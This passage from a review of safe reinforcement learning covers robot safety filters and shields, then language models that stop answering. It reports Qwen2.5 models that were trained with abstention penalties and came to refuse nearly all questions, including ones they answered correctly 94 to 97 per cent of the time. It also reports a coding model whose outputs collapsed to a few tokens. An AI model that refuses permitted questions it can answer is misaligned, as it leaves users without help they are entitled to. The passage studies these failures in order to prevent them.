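Shaping has also worked on real robots. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) learned a potential from five demonstrations per task. The system tracks points on the gripper and the objects in video, and a language model writes a formula that turns their positions into a measure of progress. After 20 minutes of training with this potential, a Franka arm opened a box and inserted a peg in 20 out of 20 attempts at each task. With only a sparse reward, it failed every attempt at both tasks after 40 minutes. After an hour, it inserted the peg in 8 out of 20 attempts but still could not open the box. On a longer task, unscrewing a light bulb, the shaped learner succeeded in 9 out of 20 attempts after an hour and the sparse one in none. The policies also started from 5 to 20 demonstrations, so demonstrations without a better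 reward were not enough in the time available.

Xu and colleagues had to modify ordinary potential-based shaping for these tasks. An arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment ends in a low-potential state, so its return is almost the same as if it had never grasped the object. They added a second potential that records the furthest milestone reached and does not fall when the arm drops something. Because the milestone counts as part of the state, the added potential does not change the best policy.

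Designing a useful shaping potential requires knowing the route to the goal. In a gridworld, the shortest path is easy to compute from the map, but for a robot, the designer has to know which intermediate states bring success closer. If a safety filter blocks the direct route, a potential based on straight-line distance can be as misleading as it would be if a wall were in the way.

### Exploring from a policy that is already safe

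Many designers already have a cautious policy that works, for example one trained in a simulator. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy, called a prior, both as the filter's fallback and as the standard that the learner has to beat. Their algorithm, SOOPER, also learns a model of the robot's dynamics and estimates how uncertain the model is. At step $t$ the robot may carry out the learner's proposed action $a_t$ only if

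$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, \bar Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted safety cost so far, $d$ is the permitted total, and $\bar Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior. If the condition fails, the prior takes over.

The learner practises inside the learned model. A simulated attempt ends at the point where the prior would take over, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of what the prior would have earned from there. The learner therefore loses no more from an intervention than the return it gives up by handing over to the prior. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for interventions, as the method of Wagener and colleagues requires, and a competent prior earns more than a robot that stands still. SOOPER adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. As the model improves, the pessimistic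 estimate of danger falls and the filter permits more actions.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy's expected cost, though not necessarily its actual cost, stays within the limit in every training episode. They also prove that the policy's average shortfall from the best safe policy tends to zero as the number of episodes grows.

SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior had trained on. It kept to the safety constraint on all five and performed at least as well as any other method that did. It also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting from a prior that came from a simple physics simulator. In five training runs, the car earned about twice the prior's reward and never broke the constraint.

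The theorems require a prior policy that is safe from the start and a model with accurate uncertainty estimates. A new task may have no such policy. Standing still would often be safe enough to serve as one, but it would give the learner no data from near the goal. The race car began with a policy that could already drive, so the experiment shows that a learner can safely improve on timid behaviour but provides less evidence about how it would escape complete inaction.

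### One demonstration on a real robot

A single recording can also guide exploration if a program uses it to correct the robot during training. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a system, AutoSERL, for tasks in which a robot moves a held object into contact with another. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

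AutoSERL uses a sliding window of positions along the recorded trajectory. If the gripper strays more than two centimetres from the nearest point in the window, the system moves it back to within five millimetres of that point, unless that would move it backwards. If the gripper gets stuck near the object, the system returns it to a safe point and replays the next part of the recording. The guidance ends once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions. These interventions push the robot towards the goal, whereas a filter that stops the arm can keep it from getting there.

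Liu and colleagues compared AutoSERL with two related systems, each of which started with 20 demonstrations. SERL learns without corrections, while HIL-SERL relies on a person to correct the robot throughout training. The table gives AutoSERL's training time, how often the two unattended systems, AutoSERL and SERL, succeeded after that time, and how long HIL-SERL needed to succeed in all 50 test attempts.

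| Task | AutoSERL training time | AutoSERL success | SERL success | HIL-SERL time to 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 min | 50/50 | 20/50 | 6 min |
| Insert a power plug | 8 min | 50/50 | 0/50 | 8 min |
| Hang up a hanger | 33 min | 50/50 | 0/50 | 48 min |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 50/50 | 6/50 | 60 min |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 50/50 | 0/50 | 70 min |
| Open a drawer | 45 min | 50/50 | 0/50 | 45 min |

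This is strong evidence that how a learner uses demonstrations matters more than their number. With 20 recordings and no guidance, the robot never succeeded at four of the six tasks. The robot also did more than copy its one recording, since on the plug task the learned policy needed 54 steps and the recorded trajectory took 99.

However, when the guidance never ended, performance on the drawer task peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the robot relying on the corrections. When they kept the sliding window but removed the recovery from stuck positions, the robot did worse than SERL, because the window could lead it into near-failures it could not escape.

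AutoSERL needs conditions to stay close to those in the recording. In the main experiments the starting positions did not vary, and in another test the plug's position varied by three centimetres. A person must also mark the recovery points and label successes. The system avoids obstacles only because the recorded movement did, so it lacks the guarantee that a verified filter provides. Liu and colleagues add that one trajectory is not enough for tasks that can fail in many ways.

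### When demonstrations make a learner overcautious

Quessy and colleagues' robots made no progress with too few demonstrations, but even dozens of demonstrations can make a learner overcautious when it uses them to infer what is forbidden. Demonstrations show what a careful person did, and the learner cannot easily tell whether the person avoided an action because it was dangerous or because they had no need for it.

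Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe how the inference can become too strict. One established method estimates, for each state and action, the probability $\phi(s,a)$ that it belongs with the demonstrations. It then judges a whole attempt $\tau$ by

$$C(\tau) = 1 - \prod_{(s,a)\in\tau} \phi(s,a),$$

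where a value near 1 means that the attempt probably breaks a rule. A single unfamiliar step can condemn the entire attempt. Mild doubts add up as well: if each of 100 steps has a probability of 0.98, the product is 0.13 and $C$ is 0.87.

The SafeQIL algorithm evaluates states individually. The learner receives the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty in states that do not, so it has an incentive to return to familiar states after straying. SafeQIL also limits the estimated value of unfamiliar states by comparing it with the value of a demonstrated state.

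The experiments compared SafeQIL with several methods, including VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints. Each method learned from the same 40 demonstrations per task, which a person recorded by steering a simulated robot with a keyboard. The learners received the task reward but not the safety costs. The table gives the average reward and safety cost per attempt over three training runs, alongside results for an ordinary learner that ignored safety.

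| Task | Ignoring safety (reward / cost) | VICRL (reward / cost) | SafeQIL (reward / cost) | Human (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Drive in a circle | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press a button | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

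On the button task, VICRL cut the safety cost by 88 per cent but failed the task completely. It also failed the pushing task. The person earned a positive reward on both tasks at no safety cost, so safety did not require these failures. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that VICRL tends to constrain the policy too tightly in complex manipulation tasks.

The table does not show that VICRL was overcautious in general. On the circle task, it earned slightly more reward than the person, with very low safety cost. On the goal task, it kept most of the unconstrained reward but was no safer than the learner that ignored safety. Papadopoulos and Vouros had chosen its settings on the goal task, which may have contributed to its failures elsewhere. SafeQIL lost less reward on the two hard tasks, but its reward there was still negative, and its safety cost on the button task varied enormously between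 runs. Neither method restored the competence shown in the demonstrations.

To infer constraints, a learner needs demonstrations of varied safe behaviour as well as the best route. A person who always drives around the left side of an obstacle provides no evidence that the right side is safe. If the left side is later blocked, a learner that treats unfamiliar states as forbidden has no permitted way past the obstacle.

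## Can the filter be loosened without giving up safety?

Demonstrations and shaped rewards cannot help a robot whose filter blocks every route to the goal. The designer then has to loosen the filter, which can mean three things. In the six-cell corridor, a person stands in cell 6, the robot earns its reward in cell 5, and a conservative filter keeps it out of cell 5. If cell 5 is harmless, opening it removes needless caution and leaves the robot as safe as before. If the person occasionally steps back into cell 5, the designer accepts more risk by opening it. The designer could also decide that a gentle touch is not a failure and let the robot creep into cell 6, which changes what counts as harm.

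Of the three changes, only removing needless caution doesn't reduce safety, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* implies that a designer could in principle keep removing it until the filter is perfect. The other two changes require a judgement about which risks and contacts are acceptable.

### Changing what counts as harm

Thumm and colleagues built a shield that stops the arm before contact in six of the eight tasks in their benchmark. A handover would be impossible under that rule, so the two handover tasks use a slow-down mode, in which the arm may touch the person at five millimetres a second. Thumm and colleagues describe such contact as painless, in line with ISO 10218-1, an international safety standard for industrial robots. Both modes predict where the person could be in the same way, and both leave the arm at full speed until that prediction shows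 a possible collision.

The slow-down mode allows a handover with a modest delay. If the arm covers the last two centimetres at the reduced speed, it needs four seconds, or 20 actions at five per second. With a discount factor of 0.99, this delay lowers the value of the final reward by about 18 per cent. But a looser definition of harm is not enough to make a robot competent, since no learner mastered taking an object from the person even in the slow-down mode. A speed limit also applies regardless of what the gripper is holding, so the robot could still cut someone with a slow-moving knife.

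### Restricting only motion towards the boundary

A filter can trap a robot near danger by slowing its retreat as well as its approach. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, corrected this fault in ATACOM, a safety layer that scales down a robot's movements near a limit. For a robot that moves along a line and sets its speed directly, the original layer turns a proposed speed $u$ into

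$$u_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}\,u, \qquad \alpha = e^{\beta\mu}-1,$$

where $\mu$ is the distance to the limit and a lower $\beta$ gives a wider safety margin. With $\beta = 1$, a robot half a unit from the limit moves at 54 per cent of the proposed speed, and a robot a tenth of a unit away moves at 10 per cent. The formula is the same in both directions, so a robot that tries to back away from the limit also crawls.

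The new version, ATACOM-DC, calculates whether the proposed action would bring the robot closer to each limit, after compensating for any drift in the robot's own motion. It scales the action only for the limits that the robot would approach. In the example, the robot still approaches at 10 per cent of the proposed speed but retreats at almost full speed. The original guarantee still holds because the new version only changes how the layer treats actions that were already safe, provided that the model of the robot and its limits is exact.

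Magliano and colleagues tested the change in simulation on an industrial arm playing air hockey, a simpler three-jointed arm playing the same game, and a drone following a moving target around an obstacle. They trained each method 15 times with the same learning algorithm. ATACOM-DC learned faster than the original layer on every task and generally performed better by the end of training. On the industrial arm, it scored more often and hit the puck harder. Both layers kept violations close to zero. ATACOM-DC usually had as few as the original or fewer, except in the first rounds of training, when its extra freedom led to more. The study reports learning curves but no table of final scores, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

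In a variant where the layer learned the limits from data, directional constraints helped when the planar arm controlled its speed but made no clear difference when it controlled its acceleration. Magliano and colleagues also varied the threshold for how much estimated danger this variant allows. Higher thresholds allowed more exploration early on but caused more violations. At every threshold they tried, the directional version had a higher success rate and a lower safety cost than the undirected one, so the directional rule removed needless caution rather than accepting more risk.

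### Steering early instead of stopping late

A filter that intervenes only at the last moment can still ruin the task, even though it leaves most proposed actions alone. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening to a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The arm relied on camera images and a policy that had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. The filter passed every action until a learned safety score fell below a small threshold, then handed control to a fallback policy. The fallback prevented the spill but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag.

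Their alternative, LatentCBF, is a control barrier function, so it limits how quickly the safety score may fall. If $B(s)$ is the score in the current state and $s'$ is the next state, the filter permits only actions for which

$$B(s') \ge \alpha B(s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number below 1. With $\alpha = 0.85$, a score of 1 may fall no lower than 0.85 after one step and 0.72 after two. The filter samples up to several thousand actions, discards those that break the rule, and executes the one closest to the policy's proposal. It can therefore steer the arm towards a safer grasp while the arm still has room to move.

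This works only if the score changes gradually. Human labels mark each image only as a spill or no spill, so a classifier trained on them gives nearly the same score to every safe state, and the score drops suddenly at the boundary. Nakamura and colleagues penalised steep changes in the score during training, which smoothed it without extra labels. They also trained the safety estimates on the task policy's movements as well as the fallback's, so that the filter could evaluate the actions it would have to correct.

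They ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Policy's usual behaviour from this start | No filter | Last-moment filter | LatentCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100% spills | 10% successes, 90% stalls | 100% successes |
| Safe | 100% successes | 100% successes | 100% successes |
| Mixed | 15% successes, 85% spills | 5% successes, 95% stalls | 40% successes, 60% stalls |
| All starts | 38% successes, 62% spills | 38% successes, 62% stalls | 80% successes, 20% stalls |

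The last-moment filter turned nearly every spill into a stall. A smooth rule applied to an unsmoothed score did no better, with 38 per cent successes and 62 per cent stalls. The experiment is good evidence that a filter alone can cause inaction, because the policy had finished training and was receiving no rewards or penalties. It also shows that the choice of replacement action matters.

In a simulated driving task, both kinds of filter avoided every collision when they used the smoothed score. Without a filter, the safety rate was 41 per cent. LatentCBF's average correction was 45 per cent smaller. But because the method relies on learned estimates, it offers no formal guarantee of safety.

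### Learning the filter alongside the policy

A new filter may be cautious simply because it has little data. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, designed a system, Dyna-SAuR, whose filter loosens as data accumulate. The system repeats four steps:

1. Seven networks learn to predict the robot's next state. Where they disagree, the system treats its predictions as unreliable.
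2. The filter practises inside this learned model and learns to avoid both failures and unreliable regions.
3. The task policy trains behind the filter and collects 40,000 steps of real experience.
4. The new data make the model reliable in more places, so the next filter can permit more.

For a robot with one motor and forces between −1 and 1, the filter outputs a number $v$ whose sign sets the permitted direction and whose size sets the strictness. If $v = 0.1$, the robot may use any force from −0.8 to 1, which is 90 per cent of the range. If $v = 0.9$, it may use only forces from 0.8 to 1. The filter earns 1 point for each step in the safe and reliable region and loses 100 for leaving it. An extra term in the training objective favours small values of $v$, so that the filter blocks no more than necessary.

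One test task was to drive a cart with a balanced pole to a goal near the end of its track. The other was to make a simulated two-legged robot walk without jumping too high, sinking too low or leaning too far. Over ten runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the alternatives, and on the cart task it never failed more than once in a run. Among the safe learners, it earned the highest return on the cart task and matched the best on the walking task, but a learner with no safety mechanism earned more on both.

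When Eisele and colleagues removed the term that discourages strictness, the cart's filter still worked well but the task return fell. This is fairly direct evidence that the stricter filter was more cautious than it needed to be. The cart's return rose gradually as the reliable region spread towards the goal, which the initial data had not covered. On the walking task, performance stagnated, and Eisele and colleagues consider expanding the region in systems with many dimensions a limitation of the method.

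The low failure counts exclude any failures during the initial data collection, which the researchers ran without safety constraints. The cart needed 30,000 initial steps and the walker 4 million, the same number as in 100 cycles of filtered training. A designer could use existing recordings instead, but a new robot may not have any. The task policy also lost reward in proportion to each correction by the filter, so the results do not show what loosening the filter would achieve without that penalty.

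### Choosing how much risk to accept

Some filters let the designer set the acceptable risk directly. The shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* calculates the probability that an action will eventually lead to a violation, assuming the learner acts as safely as possible afterwards. It permits the action if this probability is at or below a threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, it permits only the least risky ones.

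In a grid with lava, the threshold determines how far the learner must stay from the lava. If each step carries a 5 per cent chance of slipping towards it, the risk is about 0.05 one slip away, 0.0025 two slips away, and 0.0001 three slips away. A threshold of 0.01 therefore lets the learner get as close as two slips, while a threshold of 0.001 keeps it at least three away.

On the slippery grid, where the chance of slipping was 10 per cent, the researchers trained shielded learners five times with each of these thresholds. With either threshold, the learners earned reward early and committed few violations, so the tenfold difference in permitted risk mattered little. In another grid, an adversary patrolled a fixed route and the shield used a threshold of zero. The shielded learner quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught and earned little reward. In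 these two grids, a strict threshold still left a usable route to the goal.

Other tasks force a choice between reward and safety. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield that estimates risk from data and looks a fixed number of steps ahead. A shorter look-ahead leaves out later dangers, so it has much the same effect as accepting more risk. In the paper's gravity task, a learner visits checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are more dangerous. The table gives averages over 100 training runs.

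| Shield in the gravity task | Reward | Unsafe attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risks, 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |
| Estimated risks, 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Estimated risks, 50 steps ahead | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Estimated risks, 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| True risks, 100 steps ahead | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |

Cutting the shield's look-ahead from 100 to 50 steps more than doubled the reward but also more than tripled the share of unsafe attempts. Giving the shield the true probabilities raised the reward by a similar amount with almost no extra danger. Poor probability estimates therefore caused most of the loss in reward under the 100-step shield, and better estimates could in principle reverse it.

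The trade-off can also be abrupt. In a task with two roads, the road with the higher reward was also more dangerous. With a look-ahead of up to 75 steps, the learner received a reward of 9.57 and had an accident in 40.1 per cent of attempts. At 100 steps, it received 5.12 and had no accidents. But in a collision-avoidance task with two aircraft, any look-ahead from 25 to 200 steps gave the same result. A designer therefore has to measure the trade-off for each task.

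### The case against loosening

A filter's caution can look needless when it is actually compensating for errors in the model. The hockey-playing arm sometimes broke its limits slightly because the safety layer's model left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller, and the faster movements that ATACOM-DC made possible exposed the error. *ProSh* (2025) gives a formula for a shield that relies on a learned estimate of future safety costs. Its guarantee holds only up to a slack of

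$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\Delta$ is the error in the estimate and $\gamma$ the discount factor for costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of only 0.01 produces a slack of 0.99. If each violation costs 1, that is almost one whole violation. A designer who removes the filter's safety margin without knowing $\Delta$ cannot tell how much of it was needed.

Loosening the filter also lets the robot enter situations that were rare in training for both the filter and the policy, a problem called distribution shift. When Nakamura and colleagues trained their safety estimates without data on the task policy's movements, the filter made erratic corrections and let the arm spill the bag in 20 per cent of trials in a separate lifting test. Even the full version sometimes steered the arm into positions that the task policy had not learned to handle, which helps explain the stalls from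 the mixed start. Dyna-SAuR protects against this by treating unfamiliar regions as failures, but that makes its filter stricter at the start.

Loosening the filter is most dangerous before the policy is competent. If a loosened filter misses one unsafe proposal in a hundred and a beginner makes one every ten steps, the robot will have a violation about every 1,000 steps. With the same filter, a skilled policy that makes one unsafe proposal every 1,000 steps would have a violation about every 100,000 steps. The drifting car in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* needed its largest corrections early in training, and ATACOM-DC's extra violations also came early. If violations carry a penalty, loosening too soon could also make the learner passive, because early penalties can teach it to avoid the task. The filter is still needed once the policy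 is competent. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that an unfiltered policy does not inherit the filter's guarantee.

In the aircraft task of Brorholt and colleagues, stricter shields, which assumed the worst about uncertain actions, did not always lead to safer policies. They kept the learner on the first tolerable route it had found, because unfamiliar alternatives looked dangerous. Shields that assumed the best let the learner find out whether another route was safer, much as optimistic exploration does for a learner that overestimates costs.

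### Loosening the filter during training

A designer could avoid some of these dangers by starting with a strict filter and loosening it as the evidence improves. Dyna-SAuR does this, and so does the shield of Brorholt and colleagues. Their shield starts with a list of each action's possible outcomes, estimates the probabilities from data, and recalculates the permitted actions every 1,000 attempts. If the data put an action's risk between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a pessimistic shield blocks the action. If more data narrow the range to between 12 and 16 per cent, the shield permits the action.

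But the learner may never collect those data, because the shield blocks the action that would produce them. In a task where an ant must get around a predator, one version of the shield used a single best guess for each probability and initially treated all outcomes as equally likely. In the run that Brorholt and colleagues mapped, the ant almost never left the area around its starting point. To address this, they let the learner ignore the shield when exploring, which meant choosing at random from all actions in 5 per cent of steps. This gives up some safety to get the data needed to loosen the shield.

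How often the updates came also mattered. With updates every 250 attempts, the ant's average reward was −10.74 and 9.7 per cent of its attempts were unsafe. With updates every 2,000 attempts, the figures were 6.06 and 4.0 per cent. Less frequent updates also raised the reward on the gravity task, but they made the policy less safe. Each update can also disrupt learning, because the same proposals have different effects after it. On three of the five tasks, the reward dropped temporarily after an update.

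*Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the filter according to the learner's performance on a real one-tenth-scale race car. The learned policy adjusted the commands of a conventional controller, which took over completely whenever the car's heading differed too much from the planned line. The permitted difference grew by a fixed amount after each completed lap and shrank by the same amount when the car left the track. After 20 to 33 minutes of training, the car's best lap on the main track took 9.26 seconds, compared with 10.41 for the conventional controller alone. In tests on two tracks, however, the car with the learned policy left the track up to five times before completing 20 clean laps, mostly by clipping corners, while the conventional controller never did.

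These trials show that a filter can loosen during training while the learner improves. They do not show how much the loosening contributed, because none of them compared the learner with an identical one whose filter stayed at its initial setting. Hildisch and colleagues tested several parts of their system separately, but not the changing heading limit. Their car also started with a working controller and earned reward for any progress, so it was unlikely to become passive. A handover robot with a sparse reward would be a harder test.

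A designer can loosen the filter more safely by checking each step on fresh data. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the shield uses one set of data to construct a larger safe region and a separate set to test it. The larger region replaces the old one only if it passes. Separate data matters because a region tested on the data used to construct it may look safer than it is.

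## Do language assistants become overcautious for the same reasons?

A language assistant can also avoid giving bad answers by replying that it does not know or cannot help. Either reply is an abstention, and a model's coverage is the share of questions it answers. Developers often want some abstention, because a model that always guesses will state falsehoods with confidence. But training can produce much more abstention than they intended, and in one case the mathematics closely resembles that of a robot that stops reaching.

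### A scoring rule that makes silence safe

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study a rule that researchers have proposed as a remedy for invented answers. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −λ, and an abstention scores 0. If the model would be right with probability $q$, answering is worth

$$m(q) = q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)\,q - \lambda ,$$

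which is positive exactly when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With λ = 4.5, the threshold is about 0.82. If the model gets a question right 90 per cent of the time, answering has an expected value of 0.45, so it should answer. At 70 per cent, the expected value is −0.65, so it should abstain. The same comparison decides whether a robot's clumsy reach is worth its penalties. The rule works as intended for a model that picks the better option.

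Developers, however, train models by small steps along a gradient. They usually also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight β. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed, and it acts as an anchor. Suppose the model first decides whether to answer, and answers with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is a number that training adjusts from its original value $v_0$. Che and colleagues show that the gradient of the whole objective $J$ for one question is

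$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = \sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m(q) - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big], \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big).$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the anchor. Both are multiplied by $\sigma'(v)$, which approaches zero as the model stops answering. The anchor is meant to pull harder the further the model drifts. Its term does grow with drift, but $\sigma'(v)$ shrinks much faster, so the overall pull weakens.

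One of the simulations in the paper has two kinds of question in equal numbers, which the model gets right 90 and 20 per cent of the time. With λ = 4.5, they are worth 0.45 and −3.4, so answering everything loses 1.475 per question on average. The best policy answers only the easy half and earns 0.225. As a simplification, let a single $v$ govern both kinds, with $v_0 = 2$ and β = 0.01:

| $v$ | Chance of answering | Average reward | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
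|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | −1.30 | −0.155 | 0 |
| −2 | 12% | −0.18 | −0.155 | +0.004 |
| −7 | 0.09% | −0.0013 | −0.0013 | +0.00008 |

The average reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watches only the reward curve sees steady improvement while coverage falls to almost nothing. Once answers are rare, $\sigma(v)$ is close to $e^v$, and solving the equation for $v$ gives an average reward of roughly $-1/t$ after training time $t$. The curve flattens just below zero, so training looks nearly converged. In this simplified version, the two forces balance only when the chance of answering is about $10^{-63}$.

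The anchor is also too small to rule out total abstention. The original model already abstains 12 per cent of the time, so a model that always abstains has a KL divergence from it of only $\ln(1/0.12)$, or 2.1. Typical values of β run from 0.001 to 0.05, so the penalty is at most about 0.11, whereas the original model loses 1.30 per question. The KL divergence in the opposite direction would grow without limit as answers disappeared, so the model would keep giving some answers, but that direction is not standard.

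### What the collapse requires

Che and colleagues identify three conditions, and in the class of models they analyse, removing any one of them prevents the collapse:

1. Answering everything must lose points on average. The example questions have an average success rate of 55 per cent. That is below the threshold for λ = 4.5 but above the threshold of one half for λ = 1, and with λ = 1 the simulated model did not collapse.
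2. Questions must share the machinery that decides whether to answer. If each had its own $v$, the easy questions would move up and the hard ones down, and the model would end up close to the rational rule.
3. Abstaining must be an action that the model can choose during training.

A model can usually tell easy questions from hard ones to some extent, so its $v$ varies between questions. In the analysis, $v$ depends on a bounded confidence signal. To answer the easy questions again, the model has to amplify this signal until it outweighs the general tendency to abstain. It can do this, but the same vanishing factor controls how fast it learns, so the recovery may come extremely late. Simulated models whose signal was good enough to justify answering 47 per cent of questions answered none after 10,000 units of training time.

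The choice of algorithm can distort the rule as well. Group-based methods such as GRPO sample several responses to one question, subtract the group's average reward from each, and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of 16 contains one wrong answer and 15 abstentions. After the division, the wrong answer counts as −3.87 whether the penalty λ was 1, 4.5 or 9. A single correct answer among 15 abstentions would count as +3.87. So once answers become rare, the model trains as if λ were 1, and it learns to answer any question it gets right more than half the time. With λ set to 4.5, it would then answer questions it gets right 70 per cent of the time, even though the designer meant it to abstain on them. Discarding groups in which every response scored the same, a common way to save computation, does not prevent the collapse.

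### Tests on two language models

Che and colleagues tested this on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. They trained it on short factual questions from two datasets, mixing some that the model usually got right with others that it usually got wrong. At the first word position, the model could only start an answer or end the response as a refusal, so the researchers could directly read its probability of answering. Their estimator left out the group division, so that division could not have caused the failure.

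On 500 held-out questions that the smaller model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, and was below 0.00002 by update 8,000. This happened in all three training runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time.

The control run is the best evidence for the proposed cause. It used the same questions, anchor and random numbers, but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout the run. So penalties on questions the model could not answer had made it stop answering the easy ones too. In the collapsed model, the reward gradient was zero and the anchor gradient was below $2\times10^{-10}$, compared with a reward gradient of 108 in the control.

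The 7-billion-parameter model began more cautiously, answering only about half of the questions it could have got right when it had the option to abstain. It also collapsed within ten updates, and its median probability of answering these questions stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 updates. It then recovered, as the theory allows. Between updates 6,300 and 7,900 the median returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so many answerable questions still got no answer. A developer who stopped training at update 5,000 would have seen no sign of the coming recovery. This was a single run.

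### Training confidence instead of silence

The repair takes abstention out of training. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $Y = 1$ for a correct answer and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one, its score is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2 .$$

After training, the developer sets a threshold and hides any answer whose reported confidence falls below it. The slope of the expected score with respect to the reported confidence $c$ is $2(q-c)$, where $q$ is the true success rate, so the slope always points from $c$ towards $q$. It is not multiplied by any factor that shrinks to zero as the model becomes cautious.

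The weight α on correctness has to exceed 1. Without the correctness term, a model that is right 30 per cent of the time and reports 0.3 has an expected score of 0.79, while a model that is always wrong and reports 0 gets a perfect 1. The first model could therefore improve its score by becoming reliably wrong. With α = 2, the scores are 1.39 and 1, so the more accurate model scores higher.

Using α = 2, Che and colleagues raised the smaller model's coverage from 47 per cent to about 80 per cent, while its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. The larger model reached 98 per cent coverage and 94 per cent accuracy. They read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small trained probe. They have not tested whether the method works when the model states its confidence in words, which many assistants would have to do.

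Their experiments cover one model family, a constructed mixture of questions and a forced choice at the first word. Models that phrase refusals freely could behave differently. Two earlier training methods, TruthRL and TIAR, used a similar three-part reward without runaway abstention. Che and colleagues attribute this to those methods' penalty of λ = 1 and to training data on which the average reward for answering was probably positive. A developer can check this average before training by scoring the original model with abstention switched off. If it is negative, runaway abstention is a real possibility.

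### When almost no attempt succeeds

The Qwen models stopped giving answers they were able to give. A model that hardly ever succeeds is more like the robot that has never completed a handover. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes such a model, which had 14 billion parameters and was trained to fix real bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from public software projects. The model worked through a command line over several turns and received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. The training set had about 280 bugs.

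Within 30 updates, the entropy of the model's output, which measures how varied its choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03. Its responses shrank to about four tokens, though a repair takes many lines of code. The training job kept running normally. In nearly every group of attempts, all the attempts failed, so their rewards were equal and the algorithm had nothing to learn from. This run had nothing to keep the model close to its original version and no bonus for varied output.

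A four-token output and a long failed repair both scored zero, so the reward did not favor the short one. Verma interprets the short outputs as the model retreating from a task it could not solve, which is a stronger conclusion than the measurements support. A rare success may instead have pushed the policy in an arbitrary direction, with nothing to correct it. The algorithm may also have contributed, since a later run revealed that it had a response-length bias.

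Five more versions followed. The second added an anchor and Clip-Cov, a technique against falling entropy. The model no longer collapsed, though the experiment cannot separate their effects. The fourth added partial rewards for activity, such as running commands and producing code changes. These gave the algorithm differences in reward to learn from, but they rewarded activity rather than fixing bugs. The sixth ran stably for 146 updates, but its average reward was 0.18, slightly lower than near the start, and only about 5 per cent of its attempts passed any test.

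This sequence separates two problems that can look the same in a passive robot. The first version lost the ability to attempt the task, while the sixth attempted it but didn't learn. Stabilising the training fixed only the first problem. Verma attributes the second mainly to rare success and poorly targeted partial rewards, and limits the conclusion to this model size, reward and training set.

The proposed remedy is distillation, in which a stronger model indicates at every token what it would have written in the student's place. Like an expert that a robot can query at every step, the stronger model can help before the student has succeeded at anything. The evidence so far is thin. A trial on school mathematics showed that the software worked, but the student was already nearly as good as its teacher and gained only about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. Nobody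 in this account used distillation to fix the coding model.

### Refusals that earn reward

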